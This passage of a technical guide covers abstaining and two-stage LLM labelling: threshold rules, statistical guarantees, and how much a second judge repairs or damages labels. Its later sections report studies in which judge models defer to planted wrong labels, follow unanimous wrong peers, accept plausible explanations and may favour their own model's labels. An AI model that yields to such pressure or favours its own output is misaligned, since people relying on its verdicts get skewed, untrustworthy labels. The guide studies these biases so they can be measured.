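The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Someone searching for messages that need a doctor's attention will mind a missed message more than a false alarm, while someone collecting examples for a training set may feel the opposite. Chow's rule extends easily to this case, with one cutoff for each label:

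send a "yes" if its chance of error > cost of a review / cost of a false yes

send a "no" if its chance of error > cost of a review / cost of a missed yes

If a false yes is penalised as much as five reviews and a missed yes as much as 20, the thresholds are 0.80 for "yes" labels and 0.95 for "no" labels. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a related method that picks both thresholds from hand-labelled data by minimising the total penalty.

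Separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" labels can help even when the two kinds of error matter equally, because a model's "yes" and "no" labels may differ greatly in reliability. In the invented example, 36% of the first model's 1,250 "yes" labels are wrong, compared with 2.3% of its 8,750 "no" labels. Suppose the researcher ignored the confidence scores and sent every "yes" label for review, as Macalaba and Solatorio did with the items their earlier model had flagged. That would take 1,250 reviews and cover all 450 false "yes" labels. A perfect second judge would then bring accuracy to 98%, which is higher than the single threshold achieves with 2,000 reviews.

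However, reviewing only "yes" labels recovers none of the 200 missed messages, so sensitivity stays at 80%, compared with 88% under the single threshold with a perfect second judge. A sensible compromise would be to review all the "yes" labels and use the other 750 reviews for the least confident "no" labels.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Many researchers would find it easier to name an acceptable error rate, such as at most 5% of the kept labels, than to quantify the harm each error does. They can label a sample by hand and choose the lowest threshold that meets the target on that sample. However, the error rate may be higher on the remaining items, because the chosen threshold often meets the target partly by chance.

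*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that allows for this luck. The models in the paper chose the better of two answers, so their results are only a rough guide to performance on yes/no labels. The statistical method still works for yes/no labels unchanged, because it depends only on whether each verdict matches the human one.

The method starts with what they call a selective evaluator, a judge that gives no verdict when its confidence score is below the threshold. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people (α) and the acceptable risk that the method will break its promise (δ). The promise is that

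P(verdict matches the human label, given confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

and it should hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration items, the hand-labelled sample that sets the threshold.

For each possible threshold, the method counts the calibration items that the judge would keep and the disagreements among them. It then computes an exact binomial upper bound, which is the highest true disagreement rate at which the chance of seeing that few disagreements or fewer is at least δ.

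With a limit of 5% and a risk of 10%, 45 kept calibration items with no disagreements are enough to certify, at 90% confidence, that the true disagreement rate is at most 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 45 items would be 0.95^45, or 9.9%, which is just under the 10% risk. The number of items needed rises to 77 with one disagreement and to 105 with two.

In the invented example, the true error rate among kept items is 3.1%, but a small sample can't establish that it is below 5%. If the researcher labelled 100 random messages, about 80 would be kept items, with two or three errors, and the upper bound on the error rate would usually be above 5%. With 500 random messages, about 400 would be kept items, and 12 errors among them would give an upper bound of about 4.4%.

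Testing many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, but this can require far more data. Jung and colleagues instead used fixed-sequence testing. They started at a very high threshold, such as 0.999, lowered it step by step until the bound rose above α, and used the last threshold that passed.

Their theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true disagreement rate at this threshold is at most α. The procedure works from high thresholds to low ones, so it can only end on one with a true rate above α if it accepts the first such threshold it reaches. The bound limits the chance of that to δ. Because the order is fixed in advance, δ doesn't need to be divided among the thresholds.

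The first step needs enough calibration items. With a 5% limit, if fewer than 45 of them score 0.999 or more, the procedure stops there and keeps no labels. Before looking at the human labels, the researcher should therefore choose a starting threshold that enough items are likely to reach.

The same method works for a chain of judges. Each judge gets an equal share of δ, and its calibration set contains only the items that the earlier judges sent on. If each judge's accepted verdicts stay within the limit, the combined set of accepted verdicts does too. Items on which the last judge's confidence is also too low get no verdict.

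### How it performed in 2024

Jung and colleagues tested a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long since overtaken by newer models. In one test, the models compared chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The researchers set a target of 85% agreement with people and a δ of 10%, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

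| Method | Pairs with a verdict | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold of 0.85 taken at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold that met the target on the sample | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chain of three models with the exact bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third row is the obvious method described above, which works only slightly more than half the time. The chain met the theorem's guarantee, and only 17.5% of its verdicts came from GPT-4.

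The confidence scores came from a method called Simulated Annotators. The model sees a few examples of one person's choices and predicts the verdict, then repeats this with examples from other people. The confidence score is the average of the resulting probabilities. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot instructions, this method cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723.

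It is unclear how much of this gain came from imitating people. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the calibration error was still only 0.113 and the AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the gain on AlpacaEval seems to come from varying the prompt. On a dataset of summaries, random labels again produced most of the gain in calibration but almost none of the gain in AUROC.

Whether the chain saves money also depends on what it is compared with. With five simulated annotators, the chain in the table cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. A version with one simulated annotator cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 once, gave verdicts on 60.9% of pairs, and met the target in 90.3% of runs. The cheaper version looks like the better choice for a labelling project on a budget.

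### What the guarantee covers

The theorem requires the calibration items to resemble the items that the judge will label later. This is easy with a fixed collection, because the researcher can draw the sample at random from the same 10,000 messages. It is harder when messages keep arriving, since people may start asking about a new medicine or a new illness. The researcher also needs to recalibrate after any change to the definition or the prompt.

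Jung and colleagues tested one such change by setting the thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from another. The chain still met the 85% target in 91.0% of runs, though the share of pairs with a verdict fell to 55.4%. This result is reassuring about small shifts but is little evidence about larger ones, because both sets of answers came from the same source.

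A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers the average kept item, so, like plain accuracy, it can hold even when the labeller misses every rare case. If only 2% of messages are true yes, a labeller that always answers "no" with full confidence agrees with people 98% of the time. A calibration sample of 500 would contain about ten disagreements, giving an upper bound of about 3% on the disagreement rate, so this labeller would pass a test that allows 5% disagreement.

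Certifying "yes" and "no" labels separately wouldn't reveal this labeller's failure, because it labels nothing "yes" and 98% of its "no" labels are right. The researcher would need to bound the share of true yes items it misses, which requires a sample of true yes items. By the same arithmetic as before, 45 of them without a miss would be enough to certify a sensitivity of at least 95% at 90% confidence. Finding 45 takes about 2,250 hand labels if 2% of messages are true yes, and about 450 in the invented example, where the base rate is 10%.

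The guarantee also doesn't cover the second judge's labels unless that judge has its own threshold. In the Chatbot Arena test, more than a third of the pairs ended up with no verdict, whereas two-stage labelling normally gives every item a final label. People also tended to disagree more about the pairs without a verdict. When the target was 90%, an average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the others. A pipeline that labels such items anyway loses the guarantee on the items where it would be hardest to meet.

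### Methods from 2026

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee in order to keep more items. It limits the error rate averaged over all the calibration samples that could have been drawn, with no 90% assurance about the one actually drawn. With a limit of 5%, each correct kept item adds 0.05 and each error subtracts 0.95, and a threshold qualifies if the total is at least 1. Twenty kept items with no errors are enough, as are 40 with one error, compared with 45 and 77 under the exact bound. The method then uses the most permissive threshold that qualifies.

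With an error limit of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for four judges on three sets of paired answers. The share of pairs kept ranged from 24.6% to 98.3%, depending mostly on how good the judge was at the task. Because the averages were so close to the limit, many individual runs probably went over it.

The theorem behind SCOPE also seems too strong. If a judge is wrong 12% of the time and its confidence scores are random, the items the method keeps will have an average error rate of 12%. With a limit of 10%, a threshold still qualifies if the ten highest-scoring calibration items are all correct, which happens by luck 28% of the time. So the method sometimes keeps items even though their average error rate is above the limit. The proof treats a new item as interchangeable with the calibration items, even though the method fitted the threshold to the calibration items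 alone.

Statisticians know this difficulty well. Lowering a threshold can add a run of correct labels or a run of wrong ones, so the error rate among kept items can go down as well as up. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the general approach that SCOPE builds on, shows that its guarantee can fail badly for quantities that move in both directions. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a correction for the case of keeping or withholding labels:

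average error among kept items ≤ α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration items. K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one item is left out, averaged over samples, so it measures how unstable the threshold is. With 1,000 calibration items, a limit of 10% and a K of 3, the correction is about half a percentage point. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the confidence scores rank errors well, so in practice SCOPE's flaw may matter mainly when the scores rank errors poorly.

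Two other papers support trying a short list of thresholds, instead of every possible value, when a researcher has a few hundred hand labels. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the excess error grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds tried, and shrinks as the calibration set grows. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds only in the limit of large samples.

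In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) kept the procedure from *Trust or Escalate* but replaced the confidence score. They trained a small neural network to combine a judge's probabilities from many different prompts, so that verdicts people agreed with ranked above verdicts they disagreed with. For Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, this raised the AUROC from 0.58 with Simulated Annotators to 0.67. It also required about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset, which is a large number for someone using a model to avoid labelling by hand.

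They also repeated the 2024 test with two chains of newer judges on four datasets, with a target of 85% agreement. At least 90% of runs were supposed to meet the target. The share that did ranged from 37% to 91% with Simulated Annotators and from 43% to 95% with the new score. Each method reached 90% in only two of the eight combinations of chain and dataset.

Jin and colleagues attribute the problem to the 2024 paper's assumption that disagreement falls as confidence rises, which they show is sometimes false, but this can't be the whole explanation. The argument for fixed-sequence testing given above doesn't use that assumption. A bad ranking should make the procedure stop early and keep few items, but the guarantee should still hold. Yet with plain token probabilities, one chain kept 58.6% of the items in a dataset and met the target in none of 1,000 runs. The calibration and test items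 were random splits of the same data, so chance can't explain this result. The most likely cause is a difference between the procedure in the theorem and the one the researchers ran. Anyone who relies on such a guarantee should therefore check it on hand-labelled items that weren't used to set the threshold.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers judges that must pick the best of five to 20 answers. The method first makes a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, then either picks one from it or gives no verdict. With ten answers and a target of 81% agreement, it met the target in 90% to 97% of runs, compared with 48% to 79% for methods without a shortlist. This matters little for Boolean labels, because a question with two possible answers leaves nothing to shortlist.

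Of the new methods, the closest to two-stage labelling is *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), by the same three researchers as SCOPE. Models judged whether an answer to a factual question was true or false, and their confident verdicts were kept. For the remaining items, the same model searched the web and judged again, and a second threshold determined whether the new verdict was kept or the item was marked for a person. With a limit of 20% on errors, one model settled about 45% of the items in a trivia dataset without searching. The reference labels came from automatic comparisons with known answers, so the guarantee covers agreement with those labels, not with people.

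The second threshold extends the guarantee to reviewed items. *Trust or Escalate* also does this, but an ordinary two-stage pipeline does not. The guarantee strictly holds only for a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, however, and the method searches many pairs for the one that keeps the most items. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad therefore also report a version with the Bonferroni correction. With 100 candidates for each threshold, there are 10,000 pairs, and the correction raises the number of error-free items needed to certify an error rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence from 59 to 238. A researcher can avoid most of this increase by choosing a few sensible pairs before looking at the human labels.

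## What the second judge sees and what it changes

In the invented example, 2,000 messages go to the second judge, and 400 of them have a wrong label. The repair rate is the share of those 400 wrong labels that the second judge corrects, and the damage rate is the share of the 1,600 correct labels that it makes wrong. Both rates depend on which model is the second judge and on whether its prompt includes the first model's answer.

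### Repairs and damage

Suppose the second judge has a repair rate of 60% and a damage rate of 5%.

| | Wrong first label | Correct first label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent messages | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Labels the second judge changes | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| Errors afterwards | 160 | 80 | 240 |

Adding the 250 errors among the kept messages gives 490 errors in all. Accuracy rises from 93.5% to 95.1%, and kappa from 0.675 to about 0.745. The damage rate is much lower than the repair rate, but new errors still offset a third of the repairs because the reviewed messages have four times as many correct labels as wrong ones.

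Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes this as an identity that holds for any set of items with known outcomes before and after the second call:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × repair rate) − (share correct × damage rate)

Accuracy on the messages sent to the second judge rises by 0.20 × 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. These messages make up a fifth of the collection, so overall accuracy rises by 1.6 points.

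The same reasoning gives a break-even point for a single label. If the label has a chance p of being right, a review with repair rate r and damage rate d helps on average when

(1 − p) × r > p × d, which means p < r / (r + d)

With the rates above, the break-even point is 0.60 / 0.65, or 0.923. If the rates were the same for every message and the confidence scores were calibrated, reviewing a label with a score above 0.923 would do more harm than good, even if the review were free. Sending all 10,000 messages to the second judge would repair 390 labels and spoil about 468, which would lower accuracy to 92.7%.

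The requirement becomes much stricter as the first model improves. Reitich points out that to break even, the repair rate must be three times the damage rate when 75% of labels are correct, and 19 times when 95% are correct. At 95%, no repair rate can make up for a damage rate above 5.3%.

The threshold from Chow's rule is also lower when the reviewer is fallible. If an error is as bad as ten reviews, the threshold falls from 0.90 to about 0.77 for a reviewer that corrects 60% of wrong labels and spoils 5% of correct ones. In the invented example, 2,000 reviews remove 160 errors, so the second stage is worthwhile only if an error is worse than 12.5 reviews. This condition is easy to meet when a review is a cheap model call.

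### Rates change with difficulty

In practice, the repair and damage rates vary. Low-confidence items are often hard for the second judge too, so it tends to repair fewer errors and spoil more correct labels. Text 5220, the ambiguous question about clicking knees, is an extreme case because the second label is close to a coin toss. With both rates at 50%, the break-even point is 0.5, and reviewing such items achieves nothing on average.

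Easy items may have the opposite pattern. If the repair rate on confident labels were only 40% but the damage rate were 1%, the break-even point would be 0.976, so reviewing some labels above 0.923 could make sense.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), models revising their own answers turned right answers into wrong ones at a rate of at most 2.1% on questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, but up to 13.25% on two much harder tests. Reitich found that average rates from one set of arithmetic problems could give poor predictions for a set with a different mix of simple and complex problems. Using separate rates for each level of complexity reduced the average prediction error.

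The repair rate also depends on the first model. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to fix. A researcher who upgrades the first model should therefore measure the repair rate again, preferably within bands of confidence such as 0.5 to 0.65 and 0.65 to 0.8, since an average can hide a band in which the second judge makes the labels less accurate.

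### Labelling afresh or reviewing

A second judge can label the text afresh, given only the definition and the text, as Burleigh's second judges were. Its repair rate is then its accuracy on the items that the first model got wrong. Neither model has seen the other's answer, so a disagreement is a useful warning. The drawback is that the second judge can't use anything helpful in the first model's reason, such as the one relevant sentence it found in a long email.

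Alternatively, the second judge can review the first verdict and its reason. This lets the prompt target mistakes that the first model is known to make. However, the second judge may accept a wrong label because the reason sounds plausible, or simply because it was shown the label.

A model that is good at one of these tasks may be bad at the other. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that, working alone, each got 803 right on a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Both then read answers and justifications from a third model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which had got 786 right.

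| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when answering alone | 803 | 803 |
| Wrong drafts repaired (of 214) | 98 (46%) | 93 (43%) |
| Correct drafts spoiled (of 786) | 122 (16%) | 66 (8%) |
| Correct after reading the draft | 762 | 813 |

The break-even formula explains the difference. It gives 0.75 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and the drafts' accuracy of 0.786 lies between them. Haiku 4.5's own answers were more accurate than the drafts, but its reviews made the drafts less accurate. GPT-5.4-mini was slightly more accurate when reviewing than when answering alone. These were multiple-choice questions, chosen from ones that models often disagree about, so the numbers themselves won't apply to yes/no labels.

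Reitich tested a larger gap in ability, with two small open models and 500 arithmetic problems. Alone, Llama 3.2 got 83.8% right and Mistral got 34.6%. When Llama saw Mistral's worked solutions before answering, its accuracy fell by about 16 points, to 67.4%. This drop shows up only in a comparison with Llama alone, because a pipeline with Mistral first and Llama second is still far more accurate than Mistral.

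### The pull of an earlier verdict

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to two-stage labelling. It used 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had put each item in one of three classes, and an older classifier had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 then labelled the items again, either blind or with a note giving an attempt number and an earlier label.

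Of the 222 items the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% blind but only 11.3% when the note contained the classifier's wrong label. Telling GPT-4.1 only that the item was a revision made almost no difference (23.0%). For the 219 items the classifier had got right, the researchers planted a wrong label in the note. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76.3% blind to 68.5%, and 17 of its 167 correct blind labels changed to the planted one.

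The experiment never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label. In a real pipeline most earlier labels are correct, and a pull towards them would prevent errors, so the study measures the harm the pull does but not its benefit. GPT-4.1 was also a poor second judge for this task even when it could not see the earlier label. It corrected 48 of the classifier's errors but changed 52 of its correct labels to wrong ones.

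A study of yes/no decisions suggests that the newest large models may be less easily swayed. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to approve or deny refund, warranty and insurance requests that were close calls. Each prompt contained three similar past cases. Changing the decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39.1 percentage points. The past decisions also influenced Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

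This is encouraging for anyone using a large model as the second judge, but the evidence is indirect because the decisions were about cases other than the one the model was judging. An average near zero can also result from opposite shifts that cancel out. In one version of the test, "approve" decisions made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20 others.

Models change some of their answers simply because they are asked again, even when the change looks like a response to an earlier verdict. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, separated the effect of seeing a verdict from the effect of judging again. Seven models judged whether pieces of code were correct, first blind and then again under several conditions. The results below are for 280 pieces of code.

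| What the judges saw the second time | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First round, blind | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | about 90% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | about 94% |

The judges changed between 10% and 12% of their verdicts in every condition. Asking them again was enough to produce most of the new agreement, but the verdicts they were shown influenced how they changed their own. When the verdicts shown were random, 89.5% of the changes in a slightly larger sample went towards the random majority. A study that compares first answers only with answers given after seeing other verdicts will therefore overstate how many changes those verdicts caused.

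The pull is also stronger towards wrong answers than towards correct ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions along with the answers of six imaginary peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers disagreed with one another, and 62.9% when all six agreed on a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose less, from 32.7% with divided peers to 51.5% when all six were correct. Part of this gap may arise because the questions a model initially gets wrong are harder. Six peers who agree are also a much stronger influence than one earlier label, and the models differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always followed the group, while Gemma-2-9B seldom did.

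Not every test finds that judges move towards the labels they are shown. Under its simplest prompt, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found almost no movement towards labels that the researchers had deliberately reversed. But a two-stage design sends the second judge the items most open to influence. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier conversation affects judgments, notes that a small nudge can change the answer on an ambiguous item.

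### When the pull helps

The first model's reason can sway the second judge, as its verdict can. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. With a plain explanation, the judges rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of right answers, down from 23.3%.

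Rejecting an answer here is like changing a yes/no label, so the explanation led judges to correct fewer wrong answers and spoil fewer right ones. Whether that is good depends on how many of the first answers are right. About half were right in this study, and the judges' accuracy fell by less than two points. If 80% had been right, as in the sent messages, rejections would have lowered accuracy by about 10 points for blind judges and about 4 points for judges who saw an explanation.

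In the invented example, each percentage point of damage cancels four points of repair. Suppose that showing the first verdict cut the repair rate from 60% to 50% and the damage rate from 5% to 2%. The second judge would then repair 200 labels and spoil 32, raising the net gain slightly, from 160 labels to 168. If showing the verdict instead halved both rates, the net gain would fall to 80. A drift towards the first verdict can therefore help or hurt, and the only way to find out which is to run both prompts on the same hand-labelled items.

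In two studies, warning the second judge not to rely on the first verdict reduced that verdict's influence but did not remove it. In the compliance study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a warning stopped the planted labels from lowering accuracy, but GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer errors when it saw the classifier's wrong label (22.5%) than when it had the same warning but did not see the label (29.7%). In the study by Yao and colleagues, the most effective warning reduced the pull on DeepSeek from 39.0 points to 21.8.

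Warnings can also replace one kind of error with the other. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that used an incomplete record to check whether documents were up to date. Telling three of the judges that the record might be incomplete or unreliable led them to catch most of the problems they had missed, but also brought back their false alarms. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to ignoring it, rather than deciding for each item whether to rely on it.

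Labelling afresh is the better default for yes/no questions about short texts. The prompt needs no warning about the first model's label, and disagreement between the two models stays informative because the second hasn't seen that label. Reviewing the first label makes more sense when texts are long or when the first model makes a few kinds of mistake that the prompt can describe.

### Which model makes the second call

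The cheapest way to add a second judge is to call the first model again. Without new instructions or more time to reason, the model usually repeats its first label, as it did in the grading study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues.

Early attempts to have models check their own work had poor results. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. In one test, GPT-4's score on 200 school maths problems fell from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that since only nine answers were wrong to begin with, GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones.

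Newer models are better at correcting their own answers, so the old conclusion that unaided self-correction fails is out of date, though the gain can still be close to zero. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* finds that self-correction now improves results on every benchmark it tested when the models are taken together, though Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames. *SIRIS* (2026) asked models whether flaws in a simulation undermined the recommendation it supported, then had them review their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

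A separate call can catch errors that a model misses when asked to "check your answer" in the same conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they could correct the same errors when they came from someone else. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the wrong output reduced it by 89.3%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing in a fresh session. Two-stage labelling already does this if the second call leaves out the first conversation.

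A larger second judge from the same developer is more capable than the first, as when Claude Opus 4.6 followed Claude Haiku 4.5 in Burleigh's test. But similar training may have given the two models similar habits, which a model from another developer is less likely to share.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on logic, maths and knowledge questions. One model answered each question, and the same model or another accepted or rejected the answer. Checking helped least when models judged their own answers, more when the judge came from the same family, and most when it came from another family. The more alike two models' answers were, the less the check helped. Some newer models may gain little from judging their own answers because they already check their work while answering. Qwen3 models showed signs of this in 96% of their answers,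 compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Lu and colleagues measured the accuracy of accepted answers, assuming that a model could keep trying until the checker accepted one. A yes/no label allows only one alternative, so the size of their gains doesn't carry over, though the order probably does. A judge from another developer still needs to be capable, however, and a weak one could easily damage more labels than it repairs. The next two sections cover a judge's tendency to favour its own model and the errors that two models share.

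### The Apache emails

Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) give one of the most detailed accounts of a second judge that reviews yes/no labels in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*. They studied 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, discussed whether new projects had succeeded. GPT-4o answered six questions about each email, such as whether the writer commented on how well mentors had supported the project, and gave a short reason for each label.

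The first stage did well in testing, with F1 scores (which combine precision and sensitivity) between 0.74 and 1.00 on 120 emails labelled by two experts. But when one of the researchers checked 60 "yes" labels per question from the full collection, 8% to 53% (54% in the paper's summary) were wrong, depending on the question. The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but it is one minus precision.

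Nearly all the errors were of two kinds. Sometimes GPT-4o ignored a limit in the definition, for instance by counting any mention of a mentor. In other cases the writer argued about whether a criterion should matter without saying whether the project met it.

A second call to GPT-4o then reviewed every "yes" label for the four questions with the most errors. The prompt contained the definition, the email, the first judge's reason and a description of the two kinds of error. It also included an instruction, which the researchers call a sufficiency rule, to reject a "yes" only if none of the reasons for it holds up. If an email gives one bad reason and one good one, the "yes" should stand. Without this rule, GPT-4o tended to reject a label as soon as it found any fault. The researchers repeated the rule in capital letters, but GPT-4o still sometimes broke it.

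The counts below are calculated from the paper's rates. The F1 scores measure the whole pipeline and are estimated from 150 random emails and the checked "yes" labels.

| Question | Wrong "yes" labels repaired | Correct "yes" labels spoiled | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural alignment | 12 of 16 (75%) | 3 of 44 (7%) | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Mentor engagement | 27 of 32 (84%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 0.55 | 0.79 |
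| Policy compliance | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 48 (0%) | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Technical and market | 21 of 28 (75%) | 2 of 32 (6%) | 0.52 | 0.69 |

In total, the second judge repaired 67 of 88 errors and wrongly rejected 12 of 152 correct labels. More than half of those wrong rejections were on mentor engagement, where the prompt had an extra instruction to be suspicious of people who only said they were mentors. The second judge still helped a great deal there because more than half of the labels it reviewed were wrong. But it rejected 25% of the correct ones, so it would have introduced more errors than it repaired if more than about 77% of the labels had been right.

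These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers identified the two kinds of error from the same 240 labels they then used to score the second judge, and those labels also went into the F1 estimates. The person who checked the labels had read GPT-4o's reasons, which may have influenced some decisions.

The second judge also had better instructions than the first. Until they checked the labels, the researchers hadn't realised how often people discussed a criterion without applying it. They put a warning about this in the second prompt but didn't rerun the first stage with it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the clearer instructions, which could be added to the first prompt at no extra cost.

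Reviewing only "yes" labels required few reviews, since they made up 15% of the total, but it cannot correct emails that the first model wrongly labelled "no". If the second judge is fallible, the review also lowers sensitivity, because every wrong rejection adds a missed case. In the invented example, reviewing all 1,250 "yes" labels with a repair rate of 60% and a damage rate of 5% would remove 270 false "yes" labels and lose 40 correct ones. Precision would rise from 64% to 81%, but sensitivity would fall from 80% to 76%.

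Dunivin and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to have the first model assign "yes" more readily, so that it misses less and leaves more wrong "yes" labels for the second judge to remove. The other is to check a sample of "no" labels by hand and, if many are wrong, to have the second judge review the "no" labels too. The sufficiency rule then works in reverse, and a "no" becomes a "yes" if the text contains any valid reason for a "yes".

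### When the second judge cannot decide

A true/false format makes the second judge give an answer even when the definition doesn't settle the question. A third option lets it pass the item to a person.

```
text 5220:  "Is it normal for knees to click?"
second judge:
  reason:   "Could be a worry about a symptom or plain curiosity.
             The definition does not say which to assume."
  verdict:  cannot decide
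action:     send to a person
```

Relying only on the option to decline would be unwise, because the models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly ever declined to answer, even when mistakes had severe consequences. A program can also send an item to a person when the second judge's confidence is low or its output doesn't fit the format. In Shu's study, 31% of the pieces of code that led to unreadable output had split the judges four to three in the first round, compared with 4% of the others. One model was involved in nearly all of those failures, so unreadable output may be a much weaker signal with other models.

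Disagreement between the two models is probably the most useful trigger for human review. In the invented example, the second judge changes 320 labels, of which 240 are repairs and 80 are mistakes. If a person who was always right checked those 320, total errors would fall from 490 to 410. The person wouldn't see the 160 wrong labels on which both models agreed.

Disagreement between the judges is most useful as a sign of error when the second judge labels each item from scratch, because a judge swayed by the first verdict will disagree less often even when that verdict is wrong. In Shu's panel, 16 of the 24 errors came with a split vote before the judges saw one another's verdicts. After three rounds of discussion, the panel still made 22 errors, all of them unanimous.

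The person who settles these cases should ideally label them before seeing the models' output. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people resolved disagreements between two models and an existing label, but they could see all three labels and the models' reasons. If the two people still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by a vote in which the models had two of the five votes. This gave the models considerable influence over the labels meant to check them. Langner and colleagues, however, found that hiding the model's labels made little difference, although they had first shown the labels on only 40 texts.

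People won't be able to decide some items either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) had three people label each item and left it unlabelled if all three gave different answers, which happened for 2 of 478 items. Three people can't all give different answers to a true/false question, so a Boolean version would need to offer them "cannot decide" as an option too. The number of undecided items belongs next to the accuracy figure, because leaving out the hardest items makes the labelling look more accurate.

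## Whether a judge favours its own model's labels

The second judge is often the same model as the first, or a larger one from the same developer. It might accept the first judge's wrong labels because its own model produced them. This is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output more favourably than the output deserves.

For yes/no labels, a definition adapted from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, is the easiest to test:

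self-preference = share of its own model's wrong labels that the judge upholds − share of another model's equally wrong labels that it upholds

Self-preference therefore lowers the repair rate, but three other things can be mistaken for it. The judge's own model may label more accurately, so more of its labels should stand. The judge may also misread a text in the same way as the first model. For example, a second call to the first model might misread text 4117 again, regardless of who wrote the label. Finally, the judge may defer to any earlier verdict, as described in the previous section. The cause matters because hiding who wrote a label doesn't correct a misreading.

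### Attempts to measure it

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare news summaries. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. But a model may prefer its own summaries because they are better.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to subtract quality with what they called the DBG score:

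DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judgments give them

The gold judgments came from three other models, whose combined verdict matched people's on 74 of 100 pairs. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold judgments gave them 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so comparing just the two models' ratings would have wrongly suggested that Qwen favoured itself.

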